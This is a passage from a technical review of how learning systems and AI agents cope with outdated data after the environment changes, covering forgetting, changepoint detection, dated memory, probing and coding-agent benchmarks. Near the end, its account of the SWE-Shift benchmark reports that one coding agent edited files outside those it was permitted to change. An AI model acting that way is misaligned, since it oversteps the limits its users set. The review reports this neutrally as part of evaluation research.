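Forgetting beat passive retraining in every period and seed. It also beat the fresh model over the first 30,000 frames, in all three seeds for both changes, because the agent with the fresh model collapsed a second time while it relearned the dynamics. Yang treats the two as tied in the later period because the difference between them varied by seed (56, 23 and 2 points when the motors weakened).

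In this comparison, Yang triggered the responses at the known moment of the change. In a separate run with doubled gravity, the agent had to detect the change itself with a CUSUM test, which adds up unusually large prediction errors until their sum passes a threshold. The test raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarms. Forgetting then beat passive retraining by about 203 points in the later period, the same margin as with known timing.

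A run of 90,000 frames is too short to establish Yang's claim that stale data permanently holds back the passive agent. If the passive agent's buffer simply kept growing, well over half of its data still came from before the change when the run ended, so the run does not show how the agent would have performed once new data dominated. It is also unclear whether Yang capped the buffer of the agent with the fresh model. One passage presents the fresh model as a replacement for the forgetting step, while another says that the two methods differ only in whether they discard the learned dynamics. If that agent kept all the stale transitions and still reached 441, the passive agent's poor performance may have come more from its old weights than from its old data.

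Even with forgetting, the agent regained only about half its former return. The new conditions may be harder, but the comparison includes no agent trained from the start under doubled gravity or with weak motors, so it cannot show how much of the remaining loss was avoidable. All the results come from one task, and the runs with the three seeds all start from the same checkpoint, so they differ only in what happened afterwards. Yang did not compare forgetting with a buffer that merely favours recent transitions, and names this as a next step.

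When Yang raised gravity by half instead of doubling it, the passive agent returned to about 900, while the agent that forgot levelled off at about 716. Yang attributes the gap to the forgetting agent discarding old experience, much of which was still valid. The cap could also be responsible. Yang mentions no step that lifts it, so the agent would have trained on only its latest 10,000 transitions for the rest of the run, while the passive agent had more than ten times as many. On either explanation, an agent that always forgets when it detects a change will sometimes do worse than one that does nothing. Yang suggests making the amount of forgetting depend on the size of the change, but has not yet tested this.

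## The case for keeping old data and sorting it by regime

After A's success rate falls to 0.3, the 1,000 earlier records still accurately describe how A performed before the change. They mislead a system only if it treats them as evidence about the present. On this view, a system should keep its old data, work out which regime each part belongs to, and rely on the part that matches current conditions, rather than treat all the data as evidence about a single regime.

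The main argument is that regimes return and deletion cannot be undone. Suppose A's rate goes back to 0.9 and the system tries A again. If the system kept the old record, it only has to work out which of two known regimes it is in. About six tries bring the odds for 0.9 over 0.3 to 100 to 1, and it can then reuse an estimate based on 1,000 tries. A system that deleted the record needs 1,000 new tries for an equally precise estimate. Old data can also help in a new regime that has something in common with an earlier one. When gravity rose by only half, Yang's walking agent did worse with forgetting than without it, possibly because much of the deleted data was still valid.

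### Estimating how long the current regime has lasted

A system that is not told about changes can still estimate when the last one happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, showed how to do this exactly, one observation at a time. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change, by computing a probability for every possible value from zero to the length of the record.

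The user supplies a model of the data within one regime, a prior for that model's parameters, and a *hazard rate* H, the probability that the regime ends at a given step. If regimes last λ steps on average and a change is equally likely at every step, H is 1/λ.

Each run length r has a weight w(r). Let π(r) be the probability that the model assigned to the newest observation on the basis of the previous r observations alone. The method then updates the weights as follows:

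- If the regime continues, the run length grows by one, and the new w(r + 1) is w(r) × π(r) × (1 − H).
- If the regime ends, the run length returns to zero, and the new w(0) is the sum over all r of w(r) × π(r) × H.

Dividing each run length's weight by the total gives its probability. To predict the next observation, the method averages the predictions from all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities. An old observation therefore counts in proportion to the probability that the current regime includes it.

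Suppose the hazard rate H is 1/1,000, the prior treats every success rate for A as equally likely, and the first ten tries after the change bring three successes and seven failures. The chance of that sequence was about 1 in 11 million given the old record and about 1 in 1,300 given a fresh start, which is more than 8,000 times as high. Multiplying this ratio by H makes a change just before the ten tries about eight times as probable as no change. If the system weighs only these two possibilities, it predicts a success rate of about 0.39 for A and switches to B. With 10,000 old tries instead of 1,000, a change is about ten times as probable as no change, so lengthening the record no longer delays recovery.

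A false alarm also does less harm than with a window. The long run lengths keep some probability, which can rise again, whereas a window cannot restore the items it has dropped. However, the number of run lengths grows with the record. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per step roughly proportional to the typical length of a regime.

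Adams and MacKay ran the method on measurements taken while drilling a well, three years of stock returns and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the drilling data, the estimated run length fell to zero when the average reading shifted abruptly, and the predictions became less certain just after each shift. These results are illustrations, since they did not compare the method's accuracy with that of other methods.

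The method assumes that each regime's parameters are independent of all earlier ones. If A returns to 0.9, the method starts again from the prior and relearns the rate. It therefore separates old data from new but doesn't use the old data later. *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection* (2018) extends the calculation to every combination of a run length and a model from a fixed set. Such a method could recognise a returning regime if a model in the set already described it.

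### Erasing part of what a model has learned

Starting again from the prior is expensive for a large model, because much of what it learned may still hold. Li, Boyd and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, propose erasing only part of it. Their method stores what it has learned as a normal distribution over the model's parameters, with mean μ and variance Σ. When a new batch of data arrives, it considers two starting points:

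- no change: mean μ and variance Σ;
- change: mean μ and variance Σ/β, with β between 0 and 1.

The second option, called *tempering*, keeps the estimate but lowers the confidence in it. For a simple average, this is equivalent to reducing the number of past observations from n to βn. With β = 2/3, the value Li and colleagues used in their image tests, 1,000 old observations count as 667 after one detection and as fewer than ten after twelve detections in a row. A smaller β reduces the weight of old data more with each detection.

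The probability of a change depends on which starting point predicts the new batch better:

P(change) = σ( ln[ p(batch | change) / p(batch | no change) ] + ξ₀ ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and ξ₀ is the prior log-odds of a change.

Deciding straight after each batch can miss a change that becomes clear only slowly in noisy data. The method therefore uses *beam search*, which follows K possible histories of changes at once so that later data can correct an earlier decision. At each step, every history splits into one with a change at that step and one without, and the method ranks the resulting 2K histories by probability and keeps K of them. To avoid keeping near-copies, it first drops the least probable third, then picks the most probable K while keeping at least one descendant of each parent history that still has any. In a demonstration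 with two histories, the one with a single change was more probable at first, but the one with two changes overtook it at step 23.

The table gives the average prediction error, multiplied by 100, on three real data streams: features of malicious and harmless programs, readings from chemical sensors, and electricity prices.

| Method | Malware | Sensors | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempering, six histories | 11.61 | 10.53 | 7.28 |
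| Tempering, one history | 11.65 | 10.86 | 7.27 |
| Forgetting at a constant rate | 11.71 | 11.40 | 13.37 |
| Full reset (Adams and MacKay's method) | 12.74 | 24.31 | 12.49 |
| No forgetting | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 |

Tempering had the lowest error on all three streams. Following six histories instead of one made almost no difference, so most of the gain came from the partial erasure. The full reset did badly on the sensor data, but Li and colleagues tested a version that tracked only a few hypotheses and reported results for the most probable one. This version omits the averaging in the original method. In a test on images that they rotated, shifted and rescaled every few batches, forgetting at a constant rate did about as well as tempering (69.8% and 69.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10). They suggest this is because the changes came at fairly regular intervals.

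This method is a compromise between keeping old data and discarding it. It stores no raw observations, and the information it erases remains only in competing histories in which no change occurred, as long as the beam search keeps them.

### Keeping every hypothesis alive

A learner can also start with a list of possible regimes and use Bayes' rule to shift weight among them. This learner never deletes a regime, but it can take very long to return to one. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study investors who divide their wealth among assets, each of which pays out in one state of the world. They prove that a single regime change can leave an investor who learns this way with regret proportional to the total time T. Regret is the shortfall in the logarithm of wealth compared with a rival who knows the sequence of regimes in advance.

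In one example there are two states. The first state has probability 3/4 in the first regime and 1/4 in the second, and the learner knows both regimes but not which one is in force. The first regime lasts for two thirds of the T steps. On average, each step in it adds ½ ln 3, or about 0.55, to the log-odds in its favour, and each step after the change subtracts the same amount. The learner therefore needs as long to reverse its belief as it spent building it up, but only half that time remains. Until the end, the learner typically gives the first state a probability of at least 1/2 when the true figure is 1/4. Its expected excess log loss is then at least 0.13 per step over the last T/3 steps, or more than T/23 in total.

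Easley and colleagues' remedy is to add a small amount to every weight after each update. If Bayes' rule gives regime k the tentative weight λ̃k at time t, and there are K regimes on the list, the new weight is

λk = (λ̃k + ε) / (1 + Kε), with ε = 1/t².

This sets a floor of about 1/t² under every weight. In the example of action A, with 0.9 and 0.3 as the two hypotheses, the odds against 0.3 after 1,000 tries can't exceed about a million to one. New tries overturn those odds in about 13 steps, compared with 770 without the floor. After a million tries in the first regime, recovery would still take only about 27 steps.

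The floor has to shrink over time, because a fixed floor would divert some money to the wrong regimes at every step, and the loss would grow for as long as the learner kept investing. If the floor shrinks as 1/t², the total loss from it stays bounded, because the sum of 1/t² over all t is finite. With high probability, regret stays below a constant if the regime never changes, and grows no faster than n log T with n successive regimes.

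This guarantee holds only if every regime that occurs is on the list. If the true regime is missing, the learner settles on the nearest one listed, and its regret again grows in proportion to time. Easley and colleagues suggest running a second algorithm in parallel whose guarantee does not depend on a list, and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian learner falls too far behind.

### One model for each regime

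A system can also build its list of regimes from experience. FLORA3 did this in the 1990s by saving old rules and trying them again after a suspected change. In 2021 Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva brought the idea to reinforcement learning with a method called MBCD. It keeps a set of learned models, each of which predicts how the environment will behave in one regime. A running test compares how well the models explain recent transitions. If a stored model fits them better than the current one, the agent switches back to that model and its policy. If none fits, the agent adds a new model.

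Halstead and colleagues studied the same approach for classifiers on data streams with recurring regimes. When memory is limited, the system still has to choose what to discard, but it chooses among old classifiers instead of old data. Each model in a bank also learns only from its own regime's data, so anything that holds in all regimes has to be learned several times unless the models share some parts.

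Curious Replay, which Kauvar and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the replay buffer as it is and changes how often the agent trains on each transition. The agent favours transitions that it has rarely trained on and those that its world model predicts badly, so it trains more on new data without deleting old data. But the model may predict a transition badly either because it has not yet learned it or because the transition is outdated and the model has correctly stopped predicting it. In the second case, the rule makes the agent train on outdated data again.

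### Versions and dates in an agent's memory

A language-model agent can sort by regime simply by storing each fact with its date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how much this helps, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for or who led a party. The agent stores every version in order and then must answer a question about the current one. The question names the person but not the answer, so all versions match it about equally well.

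On the 468 facts set aside for the final test, similarity search put an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Murshed then compared several remedies. Two language models, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) and GLM-4.6, each used the top five results to answer the questions, once without dates and once with the year shown beside each statement. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of stored items.

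| Method | Current version first | Items stored | Correct answers without dates (Qwen / GLM) | Correct answers with dates (Qwen / GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 995 | 55.8 / 61.1 | 95.9 / 95.7 |
| Similarity search, newer of the top two first | 92.5 | 995 | 32.9 / 67.7 | 95.7 / 94.4 |
| Lookup by name, all versions kept, newest first | 98.9 | 995 | 32.7 / 68.4 | 98.3 / 95.7 |
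| Overwriting the old version when the name matches | 97.2 | 467 | 97.9 / 97.4 | 97.9 / 97.0 |

When stored statements had no dates, keeping old versions greatly reduced accuracy, even when the current version came first in the results. Qwen answered correctly only about a third of the time, because the other results contradicted the first and nothing showed which was newer. Its answers also depended on the order of the results. Qwen was 22.9 points less accurate with the newer statement first than with plain similarity search, and reversing the order of the same five results made it 13.9 points more accurate. Overwriting old versions avoided the contradiction and halved the size of the store.

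Showing the year removed nearly all of the difference. With dates, a store that kept every version did slightly better than overwriting for Qwen and slightly worse for GLM. This is a good result for keeping old data, because the test favours deletion. Its questions cover only current values, and the latest statement is always correct, so old versions can never help. Showing dates adds almost no overhead, but the dates have to be correct and the memory system has to return them. Murshed found that Mem0, a widely used memory system, does not return them.

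To overwrite a fact, the system must recognise that two statements are about the same fact, which is much harder in ordinary text. When later statements used short forms of a name ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard"), overwriting by exact name fell from 97.2% to 16.9% on the first measure. Overwriting with a matcher that allows partial names reached 71.4%. Keeping all versions and applying the same matcher to the question reached 83.1%.

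Murshed also tested existing memory mechanisms on 150 of the facts. Graphiti marks a replaced fact as invalid and keeps it, but its standard search does not use the marks and put the current version first only 34.7% of the time. Using the marks raised this to 83.3%. ERASE, which Murshed rebuilt from its published description, uses a language model to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts closest to each new one. With GLM-4.6, it put the current version first 95.3% of the time. With Qwen, it also deleted facts about people not mentioned in the new statement, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts.

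### Recording how the environment changed

Some tasks require knowledge of earlier versions, for example when a program has to support an old release or an administrator reverses an update. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests in which the same environment changes several times. In one chain of tasks, the agent always has to publish a web page on the same port, but the deployment method, file location, permissions and branch rules change between versions. Other chains follow real software projects or the changing preferences of a simulated user.

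EvoMem, a proposed memory system, adds a log of changes to whatever memory an agent already has. Whenever the agent revises or overwrites something, EvoMem records the old content, the new content, the time, the reason and the evidence for the change. It does not log plain additions. When the agent needs information, it receives results from its latest memory along with the most relevant log entries.

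EvoMem raised average accuracy on single tasks across eight language models from 43.6% to 46.0% for terminal work, from 27.9% to 28.3% for software projects, and from 47.3% to 49.0% for user preferences. These gains are small, and accuracy fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points in three of the 24 combinations of model and test. EvoMem helped more with whole chains, raising the share of terminal chains in which the agent solved every version from 21.5% to 27.6%. On the software projects, the share of attempts that broke a previously working feature fell from 9.1% to 6.3%, averaged over three models.

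One model's results on the different types of preference questions fit the idea that history helps when the question depends on it. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points both on questions about how a preference had developed over time and on questions that combined several preferences, but fell by 1.8 points on questions that applied one known preference to a new situation. Each group contains only about 130 questions, so a gain of 5.2 points is six or seven more correct answers.

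Unlike EvoMem, which stores changes without labeling regimes, *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) labels them. The system forecasts whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state will rise or fall. Its language model stays fixed after training on data up to May 2021, so the system can adapt only through its memory. Each week it stores its forecasts, the actual outcomes and a one-sentence explanation of each result. It also turns repeated errors into rules.

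The system starts a new regime when its average error rises more than two standard deviations above its earlier level, or when public surveillance data names a new dominant variant. Retrieval then ranks each stored case by

similarity to the present case × w,

where w is 1 for cases from the current regime and 0.5 for all others. An old case can still come first if it is more than twice as similar as any recent one. The system gives outdated rules less priority after a change but does not delete them at that point, although it later removes rules with too little support.

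Over 81 weeks and five periods with different variants, EpiEvolve chose the right trend category out of five 62.9% of the time. The same model was right 56.1% of the time without memory and 56.6% with continued training. After a new variant took over, EpiEvolve needed two weeks on average to return to its own normal accuracy for that period, while the other two versions needed five. When Lu and colleagues removed the regime weights from retrieval, accuracy fell to 60.4% and recovery took three weeks.

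Old data can help a system forecast in a new regime. In June 2022, in the second week of the BA.5 variant, the system had few BA.5 examples to draw on. The examples it retrieved for Florida included one from the state's first weeks of the BA.1 variant, when admissions had risen after a stable period. It correctly forecast a moderate rise, whereas the model without memory predicted no change. The old data was useful because it helped show how a new variant tends to begin, which data from any single regime cannot show.

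The evidence comes from one epidemic with four transitions. The results support keeping old cases as analogies, but they do not show whether the system would recognise a recurring regime, because no variant returned to dominance during the test.

### The need for correct labels

All of these methods can fail if they assign data to the wrong regime. If a system puts two regimes under one label, it averages over both and repeats the original error. If it splits one regime in two, each part has too little data. EpiEvolve had an unusual advantage because public health agencies announced the new variants. Most systems have to infer the labels from the same data they are trying to sort.

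A defender of sorting can reply that deleting data requires the same judgement as sorting it. ADWIN also has to detect whether a change has occurred, and it cannot recover the data it drops after a false detection. A system that keeps its data can assign labels as probabilities and correct them later, as Adams and MacKay's method does with run lengths. Labels are also hardest to get right when regimes are similar, which is when errors matter least. Telling a success rate of 0.85 from one of 0.9 with odds of 100 to 1 takes about 380 tries, but confusing them shifts the estimate by at most 0.05 and does not affect the choice between A and B.

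This reply works less well when a change affects only part of the world. In Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' test, a system that labelled all data from before the change as the old regime would set aside data it still needed about the unchanged reward at T2. To avoid this, it would have to label each place or fact separately, which would leave less data for deciding each label. EpiEvolve's weight of 0.5 reduces the damage by keeping old cases available, but the weight stays fixed regardless of how much of the old regime still holds.

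Sorting data by regime also depends on new outcomes, because stored data alone cannot show that an old regime has returned. A system that has stopped trying an action therefore cannot detect when its old records of that action become valid again.

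## The case for testing stored data against the present world

Outdated data can still be internally consistent. Once a system has stopped trying an action, it cannot discover that the action has become effective again by rereading its records or refitting a model to them. On this view, a system should treat each stored item as a hypothesis about the present and obtain new evidence before relying on it. An action or query made to obtain this evidence is called a *probe*.

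By Bayes' rule, reading the stored data multiplies the odds that A has changed by the ratio of the data's probability if A has changed to its probability if A has not. If the system has not tried A since the possible change, the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay the same, even with a larger model or longer reflection. The odds can still rise as time passes if the system knows that such changes happen, which gives it a reason to try A again.

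### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

Richard Sutton's Dyna agents, introduced in 1990, show when a system discovers a change by itself and when it does not. A Dyna agent learns from each real step and stores the step in a model of its world. Between real steps, it replays remembered moves from the model to improve its estimates of how good each move is. Sutton tested the agents in small grid mazes where reaching the goal earned a reward.

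In the blocking maze, a wall separates the start from the goal, with a gap at the right-hand end. After 1,000 steps that gap closes and another opens at the left, so the route is longer. The agent heads for the old gap, hits the wall and gets no reward for a while. Because its plan takes it to the place where its model is wrong, the agent corrects the model and eventually finds the new route.

In the shortcut maze, the only gap is initially on the left. After 3,000 steps, a second gap opens on the right, creating a shorter route, but the old one still works. The standard agent, Dyna-Q, never finds the shortcut. Its plan keeps succeeding, so it detects no error, and further practice on the model only strengthens its preference for the old route. Occasional random moves hardly help. Suppose the agent moves at random one time in ten, chooses from four directions, and needs five random moves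 in a row, each in the right direction, to reach the new gap. The chance of this on any one attempt is 0.025⁵, or about 1 in 100 million.

Dyna-Q+ adds a reason to look. When the agent practises on its model, it treats a move that earned reward r as if it earned

r + κ√τ,

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that move in the real maze and κ is a small constant. The bonus enters the planning, so the agent can plan a whole journey to a distant spot that it has not visited for a long time. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, and it also did better than Dyna-Q in the blocking maze.

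The same bonus would make the system with two actions try A again. The number of steps this takes is proportional to the square of the gap between the two estimates. If the system estimates A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, the bonus closes the gap after (0.3/κ)² steps, which is 900 steps for κ = 0.01 and 100 for κ = 0.03.

How often a system should check A depends on how often A recovers. Suppose each check takes six tries of A, enough to tell a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.3 with some confidence, and A recovers after 10,000 steps on average. Checking about every 346 steps minimises the expected loss, which is then about 104 successes. Half of this loss comes from the checks and half from the delay in noticing the recovery. A system that never checked would lose as much within 350 steps of the recovery and would keep losing after that. But the bonus grows for every neglected action, whether or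 not it is likely to have changed, so in a large environment an agent could spend most of its time checking.

### Probing after a surprise

Probing only when something has gone wrong saves effort. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) describes a module that does this for language-model agents and works with various kinds of memory. The agent stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. After every new action, the module looks up the stored outcomes of the same action in matching situations and calculates what fraction of them are the same as the new outcome. If that fraction is below a threshold ε, the new outcome counts as a surprise. The module probes after a set number of surprises in a row for the same action and situation.

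In a probe, the agent repeats the action α times from the same situation, and GLOVE replaces all the matching old records with the new outcomes. If the agent cannot repeat the action, GLOVE hides the contradicted records from retrieval, marks the situation as unverified and gathers evidence whenever the agent comes across it again. Neither procedure needs anyone to label a memory as true or false.

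Yin and Du also work out how many repetitions are enough. If an action has K possible outcomes, the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε′ in total, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε′².

The formula gives 220 repetitions for estimating a success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence (K = 2, ε′ = 0.2). If the action always has the same result, one is enough. Probing is therefore practical for a button that has moved on a website, but it requires many repetitions for an action that works only some of the time. Separate proven limits apply to certifying a stored item by any method.

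Yin and Du tested GLOVE in web navigation, planning puzzles, simulated control tasks and real-robot navigation. They report that it improved adaptation in every domain and often took agents from near-failure to high success rates. They also report that the extra interaction it required was concentrated around the changes.

The surprise test is weak when outcomes are noisy because it examines one outcome at a time. A failed 100 times in its first 1,000 tries, so with ε = 0.05 a failure of A never counts as a surprise, even after A starts failing seven times in ten. With ε = 0.15 and three surprises required, GLOVE would respond about six tries after A's success rate dropped, but would also raise a false alarm about once in 1,100 tries while A was working normally.

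GLOVE also probes only actions that the agent has just taken. It would help in the blocking maze, where the agent runs into the wall, but not in the shortcut maze, where every outcome the agent sees matches its memory.

### Test movements for a robot

The shortcut maze's problem can also arise in a robot's own body. If a motor weakens in a joint that the current task hardly uses, the robot's observations may stay the same, even though its next task may depend on that joint. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change *dormant* when the current policy would produce exactly the same distribution of observations with or without it. Passive data then carries no information about the change, so the robot has to make movements its current task does not require. It can make only a limited number of these, and must do so before it learns what the next task will be.

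The robot chooses from a library of test movements, each of which exercises one motor. For each movement, a model predicts the readings of a healthy robot and those of a robot with a standard fault in that motor. Let h be the difference between these two predictions, and r the difference between the actual readings and the healthy prediction. The score

S = ⟨r, h⟩ / ‖h‖

measures how far the readings have moved in the direction that the fault would push them. The robot sorts the score into one of a few categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor is at fault. It then picks the next movement by how much it should reduce the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis, relative to the cost of making it.

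The robot's second estimate is of G, the fraction of its strength that the motor has left. The robot updates this estimate only if the category it observed is more probable with the fault than without it, so that ordinary noise does not produce a confident estimate of damage. It then multiplies its commands to the motor by E[G]/E[G²]. If it knows that G is 0.5, it doubles them. If G is equally likely to be 0.35 or 1, it multiplies them by only about 1.2, because full compensation would overdrive a healthy motor. For each possible task, the robot computes a cautious lower bound on its return and uses a safe fallback policy if the bound is too low.

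Nguyen and Huynh compared this method with seven other ways of choosing test movements, on six simulated bodies. On HalfCheetah, a running figure, it detected 75.0% of the faults, while random choice detected 8.5% and the best of the other methods 33.5%. On the humanoid it detected only 16.5%, while another method detected 24.0%. With motors at a fifth of their normal strength, its average return in four environments was 0.850, and none of the other methods exceeded 0.689. The advantage disappeared for mild faults, whose effects are hard to tell from noise. In a separate comparison of diagnostic accuracy, the lower bound on return failed to hold in 15.4% of cases, so a robot can pass its own tests and still be unready. The method also assumes that at most one motor has changed, and designers must prepare the movements and standard faults in advance.

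### Tying a test report to a version of the code

A system can check some records without acting on the world. In their code-repair experiment, Gao and colleagues found that outdated test reports led models to break correct programs. They proposed attaching to every report a *hash* of the code it describes, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes with any edit. The report would also carry a hash of the tests, an identifier for the run, and the results.

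Before each revision, the software that controls the agent hashes the current code and compares the result with the hash in the report. If the two differ, the software can rerun the tests, leave the code alone or escalate the problem, but it cannot apply a patch based on the old report. It also keeps the last version that passed the tests, and an answer without usable code cannot overwrite that version.

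This rule would have stopped all 12 and all 34 of the breakages that followed stale reports in the experiment, because every one of those reports came from a different version. But the rule can also reject correct programs. When Gao and colleagues replayed 900 recorded repair attempts, a policy that combined a language-model judge with further tests accepted a program in 76.9% of them. Also requiring an up-to-date report cut this to 38.4%. Neither policy accepted a wrong program, so here the requirement only excluded correct ones. Much of the drop probably reflects the study's design, since half of the attempts had received outdated reports or none.

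There is no good evidence yet that the rule helps agents on whole software projects. The model Devstral Small 2 completed few repairs in 576 runs on 24 real bugs. Tying reports to versions raised the rate of correct completions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant.

A matching hash proves that the report describes this code, but the tests may be inadequate. The rule is also stricter than necessary, because editing a comment invalidates a report that is still accurate. Its main limitation is that it needs a complete copy of the thing described. An agent has that for a program, but it can't use a hash to check a customer's stored address without already having the current one.

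### Comparing each answer with one given without memory

For facts about users and the wider world, the evidence usually comes late, as a complaint or a failed task. Such feedback shows that an answer was wrong but does not show whether the stored record was to blame, since the question may simply have been hard. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, separate the two by also scoring the answer that the same model gives without the record. For each question, the record's effect is

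d = (score with the record) − (score without it).

A positive d means the record helped, a negative d means it did harm, and zero means it made no difference. The system can produce the second answer in the background, so the user does not wait for it.

Background answers also let RegimeCouncil keep scoring a record it has withheld, so it can detect when the record becomes valid again. Systems that stop using a record altogether can miss this change. But the feedback has to be good enough to grade both answers. If a user supplies the right address, RegimeCouncil can grade both, whereas a thumbs-down on one answer does not show whether the other was right.

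When only the given answer can be scored, RegimeCouncil keeps the probability p of using the record between 0.05 and 0.95. It then estimates d as the score divided by p if it used the record, and as minus the score divided by 1 − p if it did not. This estimate is right on average but very noisy. For example, when p = 0.95, a correct answer given without the record gives an estimate of −20.

#### Two advisors and a switching rule

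Suppose a user's record of their city turns out to be wrong. The error may concern the city alone, or the user may have moved and changed commute, gym and doctor as well. RegimeCouncil keeps one advisor for each possibility:

- The local advisor looks only at the fact in question and recommends the record if its latest d was positive.
- The global advisor adds up the latest 32 values of d across all facts and recommends the record if the sum is positive.

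When the advisors disagree, RegimeCouncil computes the score each one's recommendations would have earned on the latest eight questions with feedback. It follows the global advisor if that score is strictly higher than the local advisor's, and the local advisor otherwise. If one advisor does better on eight scored questions in a row, the rule selects it within 8 + τ decisions, where τ is the longest delay before feedback arrives.

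Kang and colleagues prove that neither the global advisor nor the local advisor is enough alone. If most questions concern a fact with a valid record and a fixed share concern a fact with a stale one, the global sum stays positive, so the global advisor is wrong about the second fact every time. If each question concerns a new fact, the local advisor has no history to use and always withholds valid records. In both cases the loss grows in proportion to the number of questions.

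#### Why the question and the record are not enough

Kang and colleagues also prove that a policy which sees only the current question and the retrieved record has a minimum average loss. Suppose that the two look the same whether the record is valid or stale. The policy must then behave in the same way in both situations. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the loss from a given choice in each situation, compared with the best choice there, and suppose that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is at least Δ for both choices. If such a case arises n times, and a share q of these fall in the less common situation, each situation occurs at least nq times. The total loss is therefore at least nq(ρ₀ + ρ₁), which is at least nqΔ. Choosing at random only averages over choices that all obey this bound. If a share p of all questions is ambiguous in this way, the average loss per question is at least

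pqΔ.

For example, suppose a valid record always gives the right answer, a stale one always gives the wrong answer, and the model is right 40% of the time without the record. Using a stale record loses 0.4, and withholding a valid one loses 0.6, so Δ is 0.4. If every question is ambiguous and the record is stale 30% of the time, no policy of this kind can lose less than 0.12 per question on average. The same lower bound applies to a more capable reader of the same question and record.

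A policy that remembers past feedback can do better. With K facts and S changes in total, following each fact's latest d keeps the average loss over T questions below

(S + K)m / T,

where m is the largest number of questions about one fact within the feedback delay. This bound approaches zero as T grows. It assumes that every comparison points the right way, whereas in the experiments many were ties because both answers were right or both were wrong. The floor depends on an assumption too, that nothing in the question or record indicates its age. Murshed's dated facts violate it, and there the models nearly always picked the current version.

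#### Results

Kang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4o on facts that change at hidden times. They removed dates and words such as "currently". The prompt for the answer without the record still showed both versions of the fact, in arbitrary order, so the model had to guess between them. In the main test, each of 16 facts came up 22 times, and the store was updated only every 96 questions. RegimeCouncil was right 70.2% to 73.3% of the time, 2.0 to 2.3 points more than the better of the two advisors. The gain in each single run is uncertain, but the pooled gain is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.1. On real facts that changed between 2000 and 2023, the gain was 3.0 to 5.4 points.

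RegimeCouncil beat the better advisor in all 30 test settings, which is a strong result because the better advisor was not always the same one. The table compares it with simpler rules that use the same feedback. The last column comes from a separate test in which groups of facts changed together, and it covers only the questions on which the advisors disagreed.

| Rule | Average accuracy, 30 settings (%) | Harmful uses of a record (of 33,792 questions) | Accuracy when facts change together (%) |
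|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever advisor did better recently | 71.7 | 746 | 94.2 |
| Local advisor, with global advice only when it has no clear evidence | 72.4 | 752 | 66.3 |
| RegimeCouncil | 71.6 | 707 | 94.2 |
| RegimeCouncil, with global advice when local evidence is unclear | 72.3 | 748 | 94.2 |

The details of the switching rule matter little here, since following the recent winner does about as well. In a test designed to measure harm, the main benefit of RegimeCouncil over always using the record was fewer errors caused by stale records. Harmful uses of a record fell from 23 to 8, while Qwen's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 76.7% to 78.4%.

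Late feedback weakens the method. With 16 facts, the default version had a 5.8-point advantage on questions where the advisors disagreed when feedback arrived after one question. This became a 1.2-point deficit at a delay of eight questions and a 24.4-point deficit at 96. The advantage disappeared because the local advisor withholds every record for which it has no clear evidence. The version in the last row of the table still had a 6.2-point advantage at a delay of 96. When feedback covered only the given answer, the default version's average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.9%.

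### Whether coding agents look for fresh evidence

These methods build the checking into the software around the model. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents cope without such software. The researchers saved an agent's state partway through a programming task and continued from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, a restarted process or a revised goal. They tested 17 agents on 120 scenarios in 12 families, with the change introduced at nine different points.

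The main score counts an attempt as successful only if both continuations succeed, or if the agent had verifiably finished before the change. A continuation succeeds only if it passes every applicable check. The checks cover whether the agent completed the task, preserved other people's work, and looked at the current state between the change and its first edit. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.4% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones, and its main score was 20.3%.

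All 17 agents scored zero on the stale-evidence scenarios, in which the code stays the same but the channel that supplies evidence about the task starts returning an outdated result. The agent has to restore the channel and fetch current evidence before it edits anything or declares the task done.

This zero does not mean that no agent looked for fresh evidence. Huang and colleagues describe two of the ten scenarios in detail, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, the unchanged continuation also failed, so the paired score would have been zero whatever the agent did after the change. In one, the agent repaired the code and ran tests but never restored the channel. In the other, it restored the channel, then edited the code without fetching anything through it. The edited code passed the task's own tests, although the agent had also edited outside the permitted files.

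SWE-Shift measures success, so the share of agents that seek evidence unprompted remains unknown. The recorded runs suggest that this share depends on the kind of change, since agents seem readier to reread code than to question whether a test result is current. In at least half of the 24 runs that Huang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol inspected the current state before its first edit, usually by rereading the changed files.

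Prompting agents to check the current state helps only partly. For five of the agents, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the paired score by 6.0 to 8.7 points, but no agent scored above 17.5%. In four of the five, removing the old conversation produced the largest gain, which supports the case for discarding old data as much as the case for testing it.

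### The costs and limits of probing

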